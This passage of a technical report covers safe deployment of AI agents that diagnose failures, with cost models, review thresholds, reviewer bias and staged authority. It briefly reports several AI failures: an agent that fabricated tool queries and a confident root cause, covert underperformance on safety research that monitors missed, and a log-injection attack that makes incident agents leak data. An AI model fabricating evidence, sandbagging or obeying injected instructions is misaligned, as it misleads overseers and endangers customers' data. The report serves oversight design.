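Compared with doing nothing, the router gained 22 bookings, or 5.5 percentage points. A plain rerun produced more than half of that gain, and escalating everything produced five more bookings than the router. The router would be worth using only if it saved enough money or staff time to make up for those five bookings, or if its mistakes were less serious than those of escalation.

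For N separate tasks, the approximate margin of error for the net change is

1.96 × √((recoveries + disruptions) ÷ N − change²) ÷ √N

With 27 recoveries and 5 disruptions among 400 bookings, the gain over doing nothing is 5.5 points and the margin of error is about 2.7 points, so the gain is clear. With 50 bookings and the same rates, the margin would be about 7.7 points, and the same gain could easily be chance. Comparing the router with escalation requires counting the bookings on which the two policies' outcomes differed. If there were 25, the margin would be about 2.4 points, too wide to tell whether escalation's 1.25-point lead is real.

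## What operational safety requires beyond accuracy

A router can increase the number of correct bookings and still be unsafe, because a success rate gives every failure the same weight. If one of the five bookings the hotel router ruined was a £6,000 group reservation that it paid for twice, the 27 it rescued may not make up for the loss.

Operational safety means keeping the harm done by the whole system below a limit. The system includes the agent, the diagnoser, the actions a diagnosis can trigger and the people who review cases. An accurate diagnoser doesn't make the system safe if nobody reads its overnight alarms until morning. If the agent can only hold rooms and a person makes every payment, a mediocre diagnoser may be safe enough.

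### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose the hotel agent proposes 10,000 payments, and 100 of them would harm a customer, for example by paying for the wrong dates. A harmful payment costs £1,000 on average and a review costs £5 in staff time. Assume for now that reviewers stop every harmful payment they see.

| | Cost of each | Diagnoser A | Diagnoser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful payments missed | £1,000 | 90 | 10 |
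| Harmful payments sent for review | £5 | 10 | 90 |
| Harmless payments sent for review | £5 | 110 | 190 |
| Accuracy | | 98% | 98% |
| Total cost | | £90,600 | £11,400 |

Both diagnosers make 200 errors each, but A's errors cost about eight times as much. A diagnoser that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate and cost £100,000, twice as much as reviewing every payment.

The £1,000 is a guess, but the choice between A and B hardly depends on it. B stops 80 more harmful payments and requires 160 more reviews, so it is cheaper as long as a harmful payment costs more than two reviews.

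Published agreement figures often don't show which kinds of errors a system makes. The software company Elastic uses AI to assess reports of security vulnerabilities, and its system agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. The roughly 115 disagreements could be trivial reports that the system overrated or real vulnerabilities that it dismissed. Elastic has a person make the final decision on every report, which probably improves safety more than raising agreement by a few percentage points would.

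### The review threshold

Let p be the probability that a payment is harmful, M the cost of a harmful payment and R the cost of a review. Skipping the review costs pM on average, so a review is worthwhile when

p > R ÷ M

In the example, the threshold is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%, so a payment with a 1% chance of being harmful should still go to a person. If reviewers stop only a share c of the harmful payments they see, the threshold rises to R ÷ (cM), which is about 0.6% when c is 80%.

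The threshold also depends on the booking. If the review still costs £5, the threshold is about 8% when the possible loss is £60 and 0.08% when it is £6,000. p has to be the probability that this particular action causes harm, which is usually much lower than the probability that the run contains some error, since many errors do little damage.

A fixed threshold works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in 200 payments given a probability of 0.5% is harmful. A high AUROC doesn't show this, because halving every probability would leave the AUROC unchanged. Suppose a diagnoser gives 5,000 payments a probability of 0.1%, but 1% of them are harmful. The rule skips all 5,000 and the company loses £50,000, when reviewing them would have cost £25,000.

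Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes many labels. By the 3 ÷ n rule, people would have to label 600 payments from the low-risk group and find none harmful before they could rule out a harm rate above 0.5%.

MetaCTO's *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human*, a vendor's blog post, recommends requiring approval wherever reversing a wrong action would cost more than waiting for a person. This rule ignores probabilities, so it would send all the hotel agent's payments to a reviewer, including some with only a one in 10,000 chance of harm. Reviewing one of those would cost £5 and save an average of 10p. The rule is wasteful, but it is a sensible default for a team that hasn't checked its probabilities.

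### When there are too few reviewers

The threshold applies only when someone is free to do each review. When time is short, reviewers should start with the cases where they can prevent the most harm per minute of review.

| Booking | Probability of harm | Cost of harm | Expected harm | Review time | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap room | 10% | £40 | £4 | 2 minutes | £2 |
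| Non-refundable room | 2% | £500 | £10 | 2 minutes | £5 |
| Group booking | 0.5% | £6,000 | £30 | 10 minutes | £3 |

At a staff cost of £1 a minute, all three cases are worth reviewing. A reviewer with only 12 minutes should review the non-refundable room and the group booking. Sorting by probability would put the cheap room first and the group booking last.

If reviewers routinely run out of time while cases are still waiting in which each minute of review would prevent £3 of expected harm, the company should pay for more reviewers, because another hour of review would prevent about £180 of expected harm and cost £60. MLOps Community's *Agent ROI in Production is Mostly Reviewer Time* argues that reviewers' time is usually the most consequential cost of an agent and the one that companies track least. At five minutes each, diagnoser B's 280 reviews take about 23 hours. If an update to the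 agent raised B's false-alarm rate from 1.9% to 10%, there would be more cases to review, and reviewing them would take 90 hours.

A team also has to decide what happens to cases that reviewers don't get to. Letting them through defeats the purpose of review on the busiest days. Holding them can also do harm, since a hotel may sell the room while a booking waits for review. The legal services company LegalZoom avoids the problem by making its incident agent read-only by default when it runs fully autonomously, because the company can't rely on getting a person's approval through Slack in the middle of an incident.

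### Letting the diagnoser abstain

A diagnoser should be able to return no verdict and pass the run to a person. Otherwise, it may make up a diagnosis, as happened in a test described in Grafana Labs' *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs*. A developer accidentally ran a diagnosing agent without any tools for querying data. The agent invented the queries and their results, then presented a confident root cause.

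Asking that agent how sure it was might not have helped, but the harness could have caught the problem because the agent had made no tool calls. Code should therefore enforce some abstentions by blocking any verdict when required evidence is missing.

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend recording the outcome of each required observation of the computers and networks that support experiments at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. The software would note whether the observation produced usable evidence, found nothing relevant, or was impossible because of missing instruments, restricted access or a collection error. Without this record, an empty error log could mean either that no errors occurred or that logging had failed.

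People have to diagnose the runs on which the diagnoser abstains, so a validation report should give the share of those runs. Suppose a diagnoser that answers on all 1,000 failed runs gets 150 wrong. When allowed to abstain, it answers on 700 and gets 35 wrong, and people diagnose the other 300. If those people are right, the company avoids 115 wrong diagnoses by doing 300 reviews, which is worthwhile if a wrong diagnosis costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a review.

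Disagreement between models can also trigger abstention. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the Amazon team that runs the servers behind the Kiro coding tools puts ambiguous questions to models from three providers. If the models disagree, the agent gathers more evidence.

### Reviewers who defer and reviewers who stop looking

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person might reach a different conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Reading logs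 is a different task, but ATBench's reviewers may also have deferred to the existing labels they were checking, since they changed far fewer than students disputed when working from the definitions.

The radiology results show that a team has to measure how many wrong AI suggestions its reviewers catch. They don't support the stronger claim in *AI Agents for Incident Response* (Budichenko, 2026) that human review doesn't work because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions, since even the inexperienced readers rejected some wrong ones.

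The measurement matters most where approval is easy. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* reports that giving the company's security agents more context raised the share of correct verdicts on alerts from 60% to 92%, without a change of model. Analysts now clear most alerts with a single click, which takes the same effort whether or not they have read the evidence. The agents also read analysts' reasons for closing alerts from the same detection rule over the past 30 days, so if an analyst accepts a wrong verdict, it can influence later verdicts.

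When most flags are false, reviewers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss real ones. Only 90 of diagnoser B's 280 flags are real, so reviewers may get used to dismissing them. If they dismissed half of the real ones, another 45 harmful payments would go ahead and B's total cost would rise from £11,400 to £56,400, which is more than it would cost to review every payment carefully.

A team can estimate c, the share of harmful cases that reviewers stop, by mixing test cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue. Some of these cases should include a wrong recommendation to approve. If reviewers catch 30 of 40, the estimate of c is 75%, with a Wilson interval of 60% to 86%. The team should repeat the test when the queue is long, because reviewers may be much less careful then.

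Better evidence makes a diagnosis quicker to check. A personal blog, tianpan.co (2026), suggests that an engineer should be able to verify each claim in a diagnosis within thirty seconds. MetaCTO recommends giving the reviewer the recommendation, the evidence, the agent's uncertainties and the available actions. Links to evidence help a reviewer catch false statements, but they help less with noticing a cause the diagnoser never considered.

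Preventing duplicates also saves time. LegalZoom's agent once opened four requests to change code for one outage. The company now has it search for existing requests before opening a new one, and limits concurrent runs. Kiro's agents share a record of escalations, so ten agents that detect the same incident file one ticket with the team responsible.

### Diagnosis without the power to intervene

Du and colleagues consider read-only diagnosis useful on its own. An agent can locate a failure, give evidence for a cause or name the test that would identify the cause, while an administrator decides whether to change anything.

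One recommendation is to keep separate records of the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised action and the verified recovery. Suppose an agent books a room in Lisbon for March instead of April. The diagnosis is that its planner misread the date, and the proposed change is to cancel the March room and book one in April. The authorised action is the cancellation and new booking that a member of staff approved. Recovery means the customer has one room on the right dates and a refund for the other. In a single combined record, a correct diagnosis followed by a failed refund would look like a success.

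Two of their other precautions apply directly to payments. Approval covers one specific change, and the software checks it again just before acting, so an approval stored in the agent's memory doesn't authorise a later action. After an interrupted command, the software checks what happened before resending it, which prevents a double payment.

The software that carries out the action should enforce the restrictions. At the X-ray facility, one tool server lets agents read instrument values at any time but sends changes through the single slot that also runs experiments. During an experiment, the control system refuses changes, whatever the agent has concluded. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this can't stop a command that reaches the instrument by another path, and that the server has no approval step of its own. If the harness also lacks one, an agent could move equipment without anyone's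 review.

The advice draws on working instrument agents, but the part about diagnosing and repairing networks and servers is a recommendation, with no measured recoveries.

Kiro's team applies a similar division in daily operation. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm indicated that responses from one of the AI models Kiro serves were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later and linked each claim to the query behind it. It narrowed the cause to a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and the engineer on call decided what to do next. In another incident, the agent traced 96.5% of errors to two of the service's isolated groups of servers, which an engineer could check directly.

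According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and the team can require approval for the rest. At that rate, an investigation with 100 tool calls would include about three that change something, and one could be enough to do damage. Reading data also carries some risk. Budichenko describes an attack in which someone causes an application to log a malicious instruction, which an incident agent then reads and follows, leaking passwords or customer data. None of the Kiro figures above measures how often the diagnoses were right.

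### Stages of authority

A team can give a diagnoser more authority in stages and require new evidence at each.

| Stage | What the diagnoser can do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Record diagnoses that nobody sees or acts on | Access is read-only and the logs are complete |
| Advice to a person | Show a diagnosis and suggest an action | Case-level agreement with people on a random sample from the silent trial, including unflagged runs |
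| Reversible automatic actions | Hold a booking or retry a search | Reviewers do better with the advice than without it, a paired trial shows a net gain, and staff have tested the reversal |
| Irreversible automatic actions | Pay, cancel or send a message | The upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is below the accepted level, for each type of action |

Agent Control Plane, a system for controlling what agents may do, has an "Observer" level that grades each request without carrying it out, which corresponds to a silent trial. People don't see the diagnoses in a silent trial, so the diagnoses can't anchor their judgments, but the trial can't show how people will respond to the advice or whether the suggested repairs work. Answering those questions requires comparing reviewers with and without the advice, then running a trial that counts recoveries and disruptions.

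Software teams can often make an agent's action reversible by separating the step that proposes a change from the step that releases it. In a setup described by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, a coding agent writes a fix on a separate branch, and a developer must approve it before deployment. The hotel agent could do the equivalent by placing a free hold on a room.

A reversible action may stop being reversible when it is repeated a thousand times. Amazon's 2017 storage outage began with one overly broad removal command. According to tianpan.co, the lesson was to limit what any single command can do. A team could cap the hotel router at ten room holds an hour, so that a faulty diagnosis can't tie up hundreds of rooms before anyone notices.

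Evidence that irreversible actions are safe is much harder to collect. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 are harmful, a team needs about 3,000 independent cases, all harmless. Another AWS design scores each agent over its latest 50 actions. That may be enough to notice a sudden decline, but 50 harmless actions are consistent with a harm rate of 6%. AWS also enforces permissions outside the agent's process.

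Most teams will not collect 3,000 cases for every type of action. They can keep a person in charge of irreversible actions, or make fewer actions irreversible, for example by booking refundable rooms and delaying payment.

### The 32-session replay

Developers can also use a diagnosis to change the agent for all future runs. Google's Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA) looks for recurring failures in a deployed agent's sessions and investigates their causes in a copy of its source code. According to InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026), developers changed the agent's prompts and then replayed 32 sessions. Sessions in which the agent bypassed seat selection fell from 15 to two, and those in which it omitted dietary preferences fell from seven to zero.

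The replay measured two known failures, and both clearly became less common on these sessions. The remaining rates are uncertain. Two in 32 has a Wilson interval of 2% to 20%, and by the 3 ÷ n rule, zero in 32 is consistent with a rate of up to about 9%. If the developers wrote the new prompts after studying the same 32 sessions, the improvement could be smaller on fresh sessions.

Neither count covers new failures that the prompt changes might have caused, such as an agent that now refuses to book when no seat is available. The results also don't measure how often AQuA's diagnoses are right. A successful prompt change is some evidence for the diagnosis behind it, but not for AQuA's other diagnoses.

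### Failures that leave little trace

Every diagnoser in this report depends on the failure leaving some sign in the trajectory. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* warns about agents that give confident answers and follow plausible plans while getting the user's goal wrong. Suppose the Lisbon customer's profile had the wrong date format, and the agent never opened the flight confirmation. Every step would be consistent with the profile, and a careful reader of the log would find nothing wrong.

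A model may also do poor work without disclosing it. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly did not detect when a model did worse work on some safety research.

Labelling more trajectories doesn't solve this problem, because the annotators miss the same failures as the diagnoser. Those failures are left out of the total, which makes recall look too high. In the earlier hotel example, the diagnoser caught 400 of an estimated 590 failures, or 68%. If another 100 bookings had failed without leaving a sign in the log, recall would be 58%.

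Finding such failures takes evidence from outside the run. The company can compare each reservation in the hotel's system with the customer's flights and contact a random sample of customers after their trips. Huo and colleagues recommend giving users a way to report unexpected behaviour and linking each report to its trajectory. Reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but the company can't calculate a failure rate from them, because customers don't report failures they never notice.

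### Limits before testing and audits after release

A team should write down its acceptance limits before it sees any results, because a disappointing result is easy to excuse afterwards. Each limit needs a sample size, and the team should compare the limit with the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. The limits for the hotel agent might be as follows.

| Measure | Limit | Smallest result that passes |
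|---|---|---|
| Harmful payments that go ahead | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | None in 3,000 test payments |
| Harmful proposals that the diagnoser misses | Fewer than 10% | None missed among 30 chosen at random |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | More than about 60% | 30 of 40 |
| Unauthorised tool calls in adversarial tests | None | None in the agreed set of tests |

The last limit comes from the AWS design, in which one unauthorised call blocks a release. Passing the other three limits can't make up for failing this one. Safety counts for 20% of the total in the AWS scoring system, so an agent could score zero on safety and still get 80 out of 100. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety.

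After release, people should keep labelling random samples of flagged and unflagged runs without seeing the diagnoser's verdict. An audit of 300 payments a month can reveal common problems, but if none of the payments are harmful, that only rules out a harm rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take ten months, and if the agent or diagnoser were updated in that time, the labels would no longer describe a single system. To catch rare, expensive harm, the team also needs to check the outcome of every payment automatically.

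A diagnoser can change without a planned update if it learns from its own cases. Kiro's agent stores engineers' corrections and uses them in every later session. The software that captured these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending, and bad lessons entered the agent's memory. Du and colleagues recommend that experts test and approve each proposed lesson, and that the team keep earlier versions so it can undo a bad lesson.

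The team also needs to decide in advance how it will respond to a bad audit. AWS promotes agents slowly and demotes them immediately. Immediate demotion will sometimes be unnecessary. If exactly one in 1,000 payments were harmful, an audit of 300 would still find at least one about a quarter of the time. For the hotel agent, an unnecessary demotion means paying £5 a booking for human approval until the team has investigated. Leaving a deteriorated diagnoser in charge, however, could cost £1,000 for each harmful payment it misses.
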